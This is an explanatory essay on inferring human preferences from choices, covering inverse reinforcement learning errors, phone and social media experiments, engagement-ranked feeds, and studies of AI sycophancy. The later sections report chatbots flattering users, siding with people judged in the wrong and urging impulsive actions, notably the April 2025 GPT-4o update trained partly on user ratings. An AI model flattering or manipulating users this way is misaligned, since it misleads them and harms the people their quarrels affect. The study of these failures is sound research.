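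The method would infer further preferences from harmful values as efficiently as from harmless ones. A machine that learned that the woman with the lawyer wants the family next door to fail could predict that she would also welcome a rent increase for them, or a bad review. De Font-Reaulx's method could also reveal that a person values smoking only because they falsely believe it has negligible effects on their health. He leaves open whether the machine should then serve what the person wants or what they would have wanted without the false belief, and writes that this is a question for engineers and philosophers together.

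### Small errors in the model

All these approaches use a model of how people choose, and no such model is exactly right. That would matter little if a nearly correct model always gave nearly correct values. Skalse and Abate began studying mathematically whether it does in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their first analysis classified a learned reward function only as equivalent to the true one or not, so it couldn't separate small errors from large ones. In the 2024 paper, they measure the distance between two reward functions. The distance is 0 if both functions rank all possible courses of action in the same order, and 1 if one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

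One kind of error turns out to be harmless. If a machine is wrong about the reliability setting $\beta$, it still gets the ranking right. Had the machine set $\beta$ to 2 for the smoker who buys 73% of the time, it would have valued buying at +0.5 and not at +1, but buying would still have come out ahead. (The error would matter to a machine that adds up different people's rewards, since it would count the smoker's wishes at half their strength.)

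Errors about how much people discount the future are much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, a machine using any of the standard models has no guarantee of getting within 0.5 of the true reward function, a distance they describe as very large. For example, suppose we add a term to the reward function that gives 950 units for lighting a cigarette and subtracts 1,000 units one step later. For someone who values the next step at 0.95 of the present one, the later loss is worth exactly 950 now, so the two cancel out. A machine that assumes a rate of 0.95 will therefore treat the added term as making no difference, and may include it in its answer or leave it out. But if the person's true rate is 0.94, the loss is worth only 940 now, and the added term makes smoking 10 units more attractive. Scaling up the gain and the loss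 together would increase this error without limit.

The same thing happens if the machine's model of the world is slightly wrong. Suppose the model puts the chance that a cigarette causes a coughing fit at 1%. A reward of 990 for coughing and −10 for not coughing then averages zero per cigarette, so the machine will treat it as irrelevant. If the true chance is 2%, the average is +10. Economists' estimates of how people discount the future cover a fairly wide range, so much larger errors are likely in practice.

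Even with a perfect model, a small error in observing behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Under the logistic rule, someone for whom buying is worth +0.01 buys 50.25% of the time, and someone for whom it is worth −0.01 buys 49.75% of the time. These two people have opposite preferences, but an observer would need tens of thousands of purchases to tell them apart. If they are almost indifferent, the mistake does them little harm. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses badly can produce the same percentages.

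These theorems show that a machine can go badly wrong in the worst case, not that it usually will. A programmer could avoid the examples above by excluding reward functions with huge rewards and penalties that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates might help, but warn that the programmer would have to be sure the true reward function was still among them. The theorem about discounting covers people who discount at a constant rate, and they leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounters. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that a machine can also make catastrophic mistakes if it is wrong about which options a person had.

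*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the practical question as how much error programmers have to remove from a model before its inferences become accurate. Skalse and Abate advise using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, examining the reward functions it produces, and perhaps combining it with other sources of data.

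## Experiments that test choices against other measures of what people want

Anyone who combines people's choices with other data, as Skalse and Abate suggest, has to decide what to do when the two conflict. Experimenters have compared choices with written instructions, advance plans, reported well-being and effects on other people. They need a standard to call a choice mistaken, and every standard they have used is open to some objection.

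### Later choices

Choices do well when the test is predicting what the same person chooses later. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose further lotteries for them, and they could look back at their choices while writing. Each subject had two agents, both running the language model Claude Opus 4.5. One agent saw only the subject's choices, and the other saw only the instructions. Each subject then chose from 13 new pairs, and Ellis and Huang counted how many of these choices each agent had predicted. Subjects received $5 plus the outcome of one lottery, which might be one that an agent had picked for them, so they had a financial reason to write good instructions.

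The agent given the choices correctly predicted 74% of the later ones, and the agent given the instructions predicted 71%. The gap is statistically significant but is less than half a choice per person. An agent given no information about the subject scored 65%, so the choices raised accuracy by nine percentage points and the instructions by six. An agent given only two choices did as well as the one given the instructions, as long as those choices didn't come from the easiest questions.

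The subjects' instructions seem to have done worse because people found them hard to write, not because words are a poor way to describe preferences. When Claude wrote instructions based on the same 13 choices, an agent that followed them predicted 73% correctly. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects'.

The advantage of choices was largest for people who broke the rules of expected utility theory. For example, someone might take a certain prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but go for the larger prize when the chances are 25% and 20%. The theory rules this out because both chances have shrunk by the same factor. Subjects who never made such choices communicated about equally well by either method. Ellis and Huang suggest that the others may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But one could also call the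 switch a mistake, in which case the agent given choices did better partly because it copied people's errors.

Because Ellis and Huang tested the agents against more choices of the same kind, their standard counts any mistake that a person makes in both rounds as a preference. By this standard, the smoker's receipts would be better evidence of his preferences than his statement that he wants to stop. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when immediate rewards or a wish to look good affect their choices. Lotteries involve little temptation and harm nobody else, so later choices are a reasonable standard for them.

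People can't reliably say which kind of evidence represents them better. Ellis and Huang also asked subjects which agent should choose for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. AI models also differ in which kind of evidence they follow. When an agent had both kinds and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Ellis and Huang think this fits the different ways the two companies train their models. If so, developers are already influencing how much weight stated preferences get against revealed ones, perhaps without meaning to.

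### Choices made in advance

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied phone use, which is more tempting than lotteries. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and analysed data from the 1,933 who completed the study. An app on each person's phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

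The researchers let a random group of participants use the app to set their own daily time limits, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and in the last three weeks 78% of them still had limits strict enough to restrict their use. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. A person who expected to use their phone exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to pay for the limits.

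Allcott and colleagues also paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group used the apps 56 minutes a day less during those weeks and 12 minutes a day less in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. Allcott and colleagues used the two results in an economic model to estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction, if they had no problems with self-control.

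People vary widely around that average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to phone use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A machine that assumed everyone wanted to spend a third less time on their phone would be wrong about many people.

In this experiment, a person's use counts as mistaken when it exceeds what they would have chosen in advance. That standard is also a choice, and the earlier choice isn't always the wiser one, as with the woman who plans to work late on Fridays. The experiment also recorded a third kind of choice. The limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if everyone had kept to them, but most participants could "snooze" a limit to get more time. Some had to wait 20 minutes for it, and a person who waits that long to watch more YouTube isn't obviously acting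 on impulse.

Other evidence supports the advance choices. Before the experiment, participants answered questions about how much they wanted to restrict their phone use and whether they showed signs of addiction. The limits and the payments improved a combined survey measure of addiction and well-being two to three times as much for people with above-average scores on these questions. But the surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

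Overuse also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the apps. The 2026 paper puts the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and stresses that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. A machine that had correctly learned about the overuse would help people cut down rather than take the phone away.

### Reported well-being

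Another way to check a choice is to ask people how they feel afterwards. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow tried this in an experiment published in 2020. They recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much each would want to be paid to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They continued with those who would accept less than $102, and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts.

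According to Allcott and colleagues, deactivating Facebook cut people's use of it by 60 minutes a day and raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. This effect is small, roughly enough to move a person from the median to the 54th percentile. But it counts against relying on choices, because people demanded money to give up Facebook and then reported feeling slightly better without it.

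Larger experiments before the 2020 US election found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* compares people who stayed off a platform for six weeks with others who stayed off for only the first week. Staying off for the full six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of effects tested.

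In the phone experiment, the payments also raised an index of reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people concentrated better and were less distracted. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The limits, which people were willing to pay for, raised the index by only 0.04, which could be chance. Willingness to pay for limits and reported well-being both count against heavy phone use, but they give different measures of how much it matters, and the well-being result depends on what the index includes.

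The main objection to using reported well-being as the standard is that people want things besides feeling good. The 2020 study found that people who left Facebook also knew less about the news. A user who would rather be well informed than slightly more cheerful is not making a mistake by staying. Others may stay because they want the app without enjoying it much, as Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction would predict. Yet both kinds of user would report feeling better after leaving. People who have left also know that they did, so they may give the answer they think the researchers want.

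The same study contains better evidence that some users had been misjudging Facebook. After four weeks away, people used it less than before and asked for less money to leave again. By Mill's rule, their later choices should count for more, because they had recently lived both with Facebook and without it. But they may have used it less because their habit had weakened, which the phone experiment showed can reduce use whether or not people have learned anything about an app's value.

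### What people would choose together

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that tested whether TikTok and Instagram are "product market traps". A product market trap is a product that people feel pressured to use because others use it, although they would prefer that it did not exist.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), each student said how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. The researchers told them that a computer would later draw an amount at random, and that they would receive the offer only if their answers implied that they would accept it. This rule made it best to answer honestly, because a student who exaggerated might miss an offer they would have liked. The students then put a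 price on two other situations. In one, the researchers would also ask all the other participants at their university to deactivate. In the other, every participant's account, including the student's own, would be deactivated. The researchers promised to carry out this large-scale deactivation if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up.

The average answers from current users were:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
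|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| The student leaves, and other participants get the same request | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| All participants leave, including the student | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

An AI that learned from students' individual choices would estimate that TikTok was worth $55 a month to each user, or $55,000 to a campus with 1,000 users. But those users would together pay $24,000 to be rid of it. The AI's mistake would be to infer that students are glad TikTok exists because they use it. Each student has a good reason to stay, since quitting TikTok alone is on average about $79 worse than quitting with everyone else. Among users who wished their platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for continuing to use it.

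This result differs from the one about self-control. A better model of the students' biases would not help a machine, because the students would make the same choices without any biases. The machine would need data on what they would choose if they could decide for the whole campus, and they never face that choice in ordinary life. The same may be true of other products whose value depends on who else has them. In a survey of American consumers by Bursztyn and colleagues, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without any of those brands.

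The most questionable feature of the standard in this case is that it is a choice about what everyone does. A student who would pay to close other people's accounts has what Dworkin called an external preference. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but a campus-wide ban would also take it from the rest. Unlike the woman who wants to close the bakery, the students would give up what they want others to give up. That makes their wish more respectable, but it still isn't obvious that it should bind the others.

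The share of unhappy users also depends on the question asked. Among TikTok users, 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it, while 60% put a negative value on it. For Instagram, the first figure was the higher one, at 57% compared with 46%. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the two measures are highly correlated across users, which suggests that they reflect the same attitude, but neither gives a reliable count of the people who are trapped.

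There are also doubts about what the students' valuations measured. Students put the chance that the Instagram deactivation would go ahead at about 45%, so many may not have taken it seriously. However, those who thought it more likely put an even more negative value on the platform, so disbelief probably made the result look weaker than it was. Students might also dislike technology companies or seeing people on their phones. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps and found that students placed a high value on the apps' existence. This shows that the questions don't push everyone towards a negative answer. It is less convincing as a test for dislike of social media in particular, since hardly anyone dislikes map apps.

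### Effects on other people

Advice about a quarrel also affects the other person in it, who is absent from the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than is warranted. They gave 11 language models more than 11,000 prompts and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Newer systems have since overtaken some of the models tested, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, so the rates may be different now.

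Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments (with the analysis planned in advance) with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either endorsing or critical.

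Participants who talked to the flattering model about a real conflict rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point (about 10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined dilemmas, this willingness fell by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a critical reply from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

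Participants nevertheless rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Each participant saw only one kind of reply and never chose between the two, so "preferred" here means "gave higher ratings". But a company that trained a chatbot on users' ratings would be learning from the same kind of signal, which wouldn't include ratings from the other person in the quarrel, who might have received an apology.

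Cheng and colleagues judge the flattery harmful because of its effect on relationships, and they rely on outsiders' verdicts about who was at fault. This approach is fair for the forum dilemmas, where many people had agreed that the poster was wrong. It is weaker for the real conflicts, because nobody had heard the other side and some participants may have owed no apology. Feeling more in the right could be an improvement for someone who always takes the blame. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they made peace.

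The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Without that comparison, the figures measure how far apart flattery and criticism left people, but not how much of the gap came from flattery making them more stubborn or criticism making them more contrite.

In July 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, printed a letter about it by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but questions the study's human baselines. Comments from strangers online may not reflect how people talk to one another in everyday life, where they also flatter each other (Meng, quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warns that a less sycophantic system may seem less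 empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role AI is meant to play, and that none is perfect. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often treat AI as a neutral source, and they got similar results with paid online workers as judges. They leave open whether friends would side with the user more or less often than strangers.

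Meng's point about baselines is a good objection to the 49% figure, since a chatbot that flatters no more than a close friend would look less alarming. It doesn't affect the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply with each other, not with what people would say. As for empathy, one experiment varied the warmth of the replies separately from their content. A friendly tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a system could presumably criticise people kindly without losing the benefit of the criticism. But the friendly tone also didn't significantly raise participants' ratings of quality or their wish to return, so a developer who made a chatbot more honest could not count on warmth to make up for the lower ratings.

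## What happens when deployed AI systems learn from user choices

Companies can collect ratings like those in Cheng and colleagues' study without running experiments. They record what their users click, watch and rate, and use the records to decide what to show them next. Social media companies do this on the largest scale. According to Allcott and colleagues, over 5 billion people use social media, for an average of more than two hours a day.

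### How a feed ranked by engagement works

A feed has to pick a few hundred posts for each user from the millions that people publish every day. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms earn money from advertising, so they want to keep users entertained. But a computer can't use that goal alone to choose which post to show a particular person at a particular moment, so engineers use measurable behaviour, such as likes, replies and viewing time, which they call engagement.

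The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways, and the system combines the predictions into a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,P(\text{action } i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight the company gives to each kind of action. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.3. An insult to the user's political party has a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.52 and appears first, although any reply would probably be angry. If the user replies, the next version of the model will predict more replies to insults.

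According to *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023), a system that learns from user choices predicts clicks, while its designers hope to identify preferences.

X, formerly Twitter, published new code for its feed in January 2026. According to PPC Land, the engineers had removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb, leaving a model based on xAI's Grok to learn from each user's likes, replies and shares. X's later documentation still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, considers the code less transparent than it looks, because earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. Outsiders have to test such a model to find out what it favours.

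### Twitter's feed and what its users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter's feed gave people what they wanted. Users could choose a chronological feed, which showed the newest tweets from accounts they followed. This gave the researchers a baseline that already reflected users' deliberate choice of whom to follow. By April 2023, the main feed also predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet.

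Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so they couldn't see the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

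The algorithm showed readers angrier tweets than the chronological feed did, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The tweets it selected were also more hostile towards the reader's political opponents or allies, and made readers feel worse about their opponents. But they also made readers happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, so the algorithm seems to have increased strong feelings in general.

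Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm satisfied people's revealed preferences better than their stated ones. That seems right for political tweets. For tweets in general, the small positive difference suggests that engagement was weakly but positively related to what people said they wanted.

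The researchers then built a third feed for each person, containing the ten tweets that person most wanted to see out of the same 20 or so. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all the improvement came from removing attacks on the reader's own side and tweets by the reader's opponents. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Like the woman who wants the bakery to close, the readers who wanted those attacks gave an accurate answer when asked what they wanted, but asking did not remove their hostility.

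A small change to the rule worked better. When a reader rated several tweets equally, the researchers chose the ones without hostility, which greatly reduced attacks on opponents without showing readers more of their own side. But the preference for less hostile tweets came from the researchers, since the readers had rated those tweets equally.

Participants had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets by opponents for them to want. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 715 American users, compares the values expressed in the posts X promotes with the values its users say they hold. According to its title, the mismatch comes from tensions in engagement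 itself. If so, predicting engagement more accurately wouldn't remove it.

### Quick choices and slow choices as training data

People scroll quickly, which may explain part of the gap between what they click and what they say they want. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that quick, automatic choices contain biases that people would not act on if they thought longer. An algorithm trained on quick choices should therefore inherit more bias than one trained on slow choices. The researchers tested this prediction using people's tendency to favour their own group.

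In the first experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films from a list of strangers' recommendations. The researchers attached names to real film reviews at random, so a recommender's apparent race and gender were unrelated to the film. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. A second experiment repeated the task with 753 white men. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for participants whose choices were not in the training data.

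| Advantage of recommenders from the participant's own group | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: participants' choices | 1.4 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| First experiment: algorithm's ranking | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment: participants' choices | 0.8 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Second experiment: algorithm's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

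The first experiment fits the theory well. The second is harder to interpret. Participants showed no statistically significant bias at either speed, and the measured bias was slightly smaller when they were rushed, yet the algorithm trained on their rushed choices favoured their own group more. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices and can pick up a bias too faint to detect in the raw data. That is possible, but a tiny difference can also move an item a whole place in a ranking, whether the difference reflects bias or chance. Agan (2025) has registered a new version of the experiment with a planned 1,600 white men, which should be enough to detect a difference of about two percentage points between the conditions.

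The researchers also compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed orders posts and learns from what people do as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users report thinking more carefully about whom to add than about which posts to react to. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens, went through the first 60 posts in their News Feed, and rated how much they wanted to see each one that a person had written. Posts by people of the user's own race appeared about 1.2 places higher than posts by other people that the user wanted to see just as much. Among 200 users in India, posts by people of the user's own religion had a similar advantage of 1.1 places. The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know in either country.

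An advantage of one place in 60 is small, and the two algorithms differ in more than the speed of the choices behind them. A subgroup of 104 American users provides a more striking comparison. People of the user's own race wrote 45% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten News Feed showed them, and 60% of the last ten they reacted to or commented on. If the ratings were honest, a machine that learned from the reactions would exaggerate how much these users prefer their own race. The users may have given polite answers instead, although none of the 50 participants the researchers asked had guessed that the study was about race.

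Agan and colleagues' results suggest that a feed that learned from people's considered answers would show them more posts from outside their own racial or religious group. On Twitter, however, the same approach showed people fewer tweets from their political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a deliberate preference. If so, learning from considered answers would help when people act against their own judgement, as the smoker does, but would do little about hostility that they endorse.

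### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users can also rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, for which the company used these ratings in a new way in training.

When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, it scores each response with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

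Suppose the main signal gives an honest criticism 8 points and a flattering reply 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If the user ratings have weight $w$, the totals are $8 + 5w$ for the criticism and $6 + 9w$ for the flattery, so flattery wins when $w$ exceeds 0.5. The developers could care mostly about honesty and still get a model that flatters, because the ratings only have to overcome the criticism's 2-point lead on the main signal.

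OpenAI reports that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company monitored early use, including user feedback, over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its written principles discouraged it. The company chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

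The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training on user approval would tend to improve those measures whether or not the answers got better. OpenAI needed something like Hersch's easy cases, where people already agree on what is good, such as a set of bad plans that a good adviser would criticise.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to consider an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. These changes let experts overrule users' choices. OpenAI still collects ratings and considers them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

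OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks these changes may have contributed. In its first statement, which a user quoted on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI more generally blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The episode shows that users in a small trial can approve of a model with a serious fault, but it doesn't show how much of the fault came from the ratings.

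### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 for less obvious harm. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values.

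They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It could press them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the trees. Or it could draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their view. The standard in each case is the person's accurate beliefs and authentic values, which is close to informed preference.

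A transcript rarely shows what someone's authentic values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A patient's dependence on a doctor's advice and prescriptions creates this potential, whether or not the doctor misuses it. One Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, occasionally asking for the AI's opinion counts as mild, and trusting only the AI's ethical guidance counts as severe.

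More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that includes rating a severe case as moderate. The first step also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because Sharma and colleagues think an AI should not empower harmful aims. A user who asked for help ruining a neighbour's bakery would therefore not appear in the results, even if the advice faithfully served that user's values.

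Anthropic gives the rates of severe potential for harm in a plain summary of the study. The table also shows how often a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, such as an expression of regret, and how users rated such conversations.

| What the AI could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs that it happened |
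|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | above average | above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found | above average | below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | above average | below average |

The approval results come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Some of those did contain signs of distorted value judgements, so the table includes an approval result for them.

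Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it could seriously distort someone's beliefs. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Users usually asked for the responses they received. They asked whether they were in the wrong or what to text a partner, and Claude would call the partner "toxic" or write the whole message. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", in which case some of these users were getting what they wanted.

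The drop in approval for distorted actions and value judgements is not very surprising, because Sharma and colleagues identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who write that are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The signs of distorted beliefs included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", so high approval is to be expected there too. Still, the comparison shows that ratings can alert a developer when users regret a message they sent, but someone who has accepted a conspiracy theory may rate the conversation highly because they still believe it.

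Even when users regret following an AI's advice, their regret usually goes unrecorded. The researchers looked at single conversations, so they couldn't find out whether a user who broke up with a partner on Claude's advice felt better or worse six months later. If the user never came back to complain, the transcript would look like a success. Finding no distorted value judgements in the December sample is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

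Most users don't rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are satisfied and half are not, and 2% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up while 1% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. Two-thirds of the ratings would then be positive, and collecting more ratings wouldn't change that. To estimate satisfaction accurately, the developer would have to ask a random sample of the users who gave no rating.

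The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the new models caused the increase. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or the models may have made fewer simple mistakes, leaving a larger share of feedback about personal matters. Only an experiment that gave similar users different models at the same time could separate these causes.

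### Testing the preference model

High approval matters more if training rewards the behaviour, so Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. "Preference model" is another name for the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 possible replies to each. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model chose the best of a growing number of these replies, from one to 32. A larger number gives the preference model more influence on the result, so if it favoured disempowering replies, they would become more common as the number grew.

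The rate hardly changed. This is reassuring, since users' thumbs ratings alone would suggest that optimising for approval makes the problem worse. But it also means that training against this preference model wouldn't reliably remove such replies. Another Claude model graded the replies and sometimes graded seemingly equivalent ones differently, so the test could have missed a small effect. The conversations were also chosen to provoke bad answers, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

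### When the system changes what people want

All these comparisons treat a person's preferences as fixed and measure how well the system has learned them. But a system that chooses what people see can change what they want, and then learn from those changed preferences.

Suppose a viewer finishes 60% of the cooking videos a feed offers and 40% of the political rants. Each rant the viewer sees raises the chance of finishing the next one by one percentage point, up to 90%. A system that optimises only for the next video will show cooking. A system that maximises the number of videos finished out of the next 1,000 will show rants from the start, because it predicts about 887 finished videos from rants and 600 from cooking. By the end, the viewing record will show a strong preference for rants, and the system's prediction will be correct. The designers needn't have intended this, because changing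 the viewer is the best way to reach the target.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a deployed feed can change its users. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the experiment.

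Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political opinions to the right. It made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

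Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow help explain this asymmetry. The algorithm promoted conservative content, which led people to follow conservative activists. They kept following those activists after the algorithm was off, so their feeds still showed posts from accounts they had chosen earlier. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this also complicates their comparison, because the chronological feed depends on whom people follow, and the algorithm may have influenced that for years. The gap they measured could therefore understate how far the algorithm had moved people from what they would otherwise have read.

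The experiment shows that the feed caused the change, which usage records alone could not show. It doesn't show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. Users may have engaged with them more, or the company may have set the algorithm's weights to favour them. The experiment detected no change in party loyalty, hostility between the parties or well-being, so a company that checked only whether its users were happy would have missed the change that did occur.

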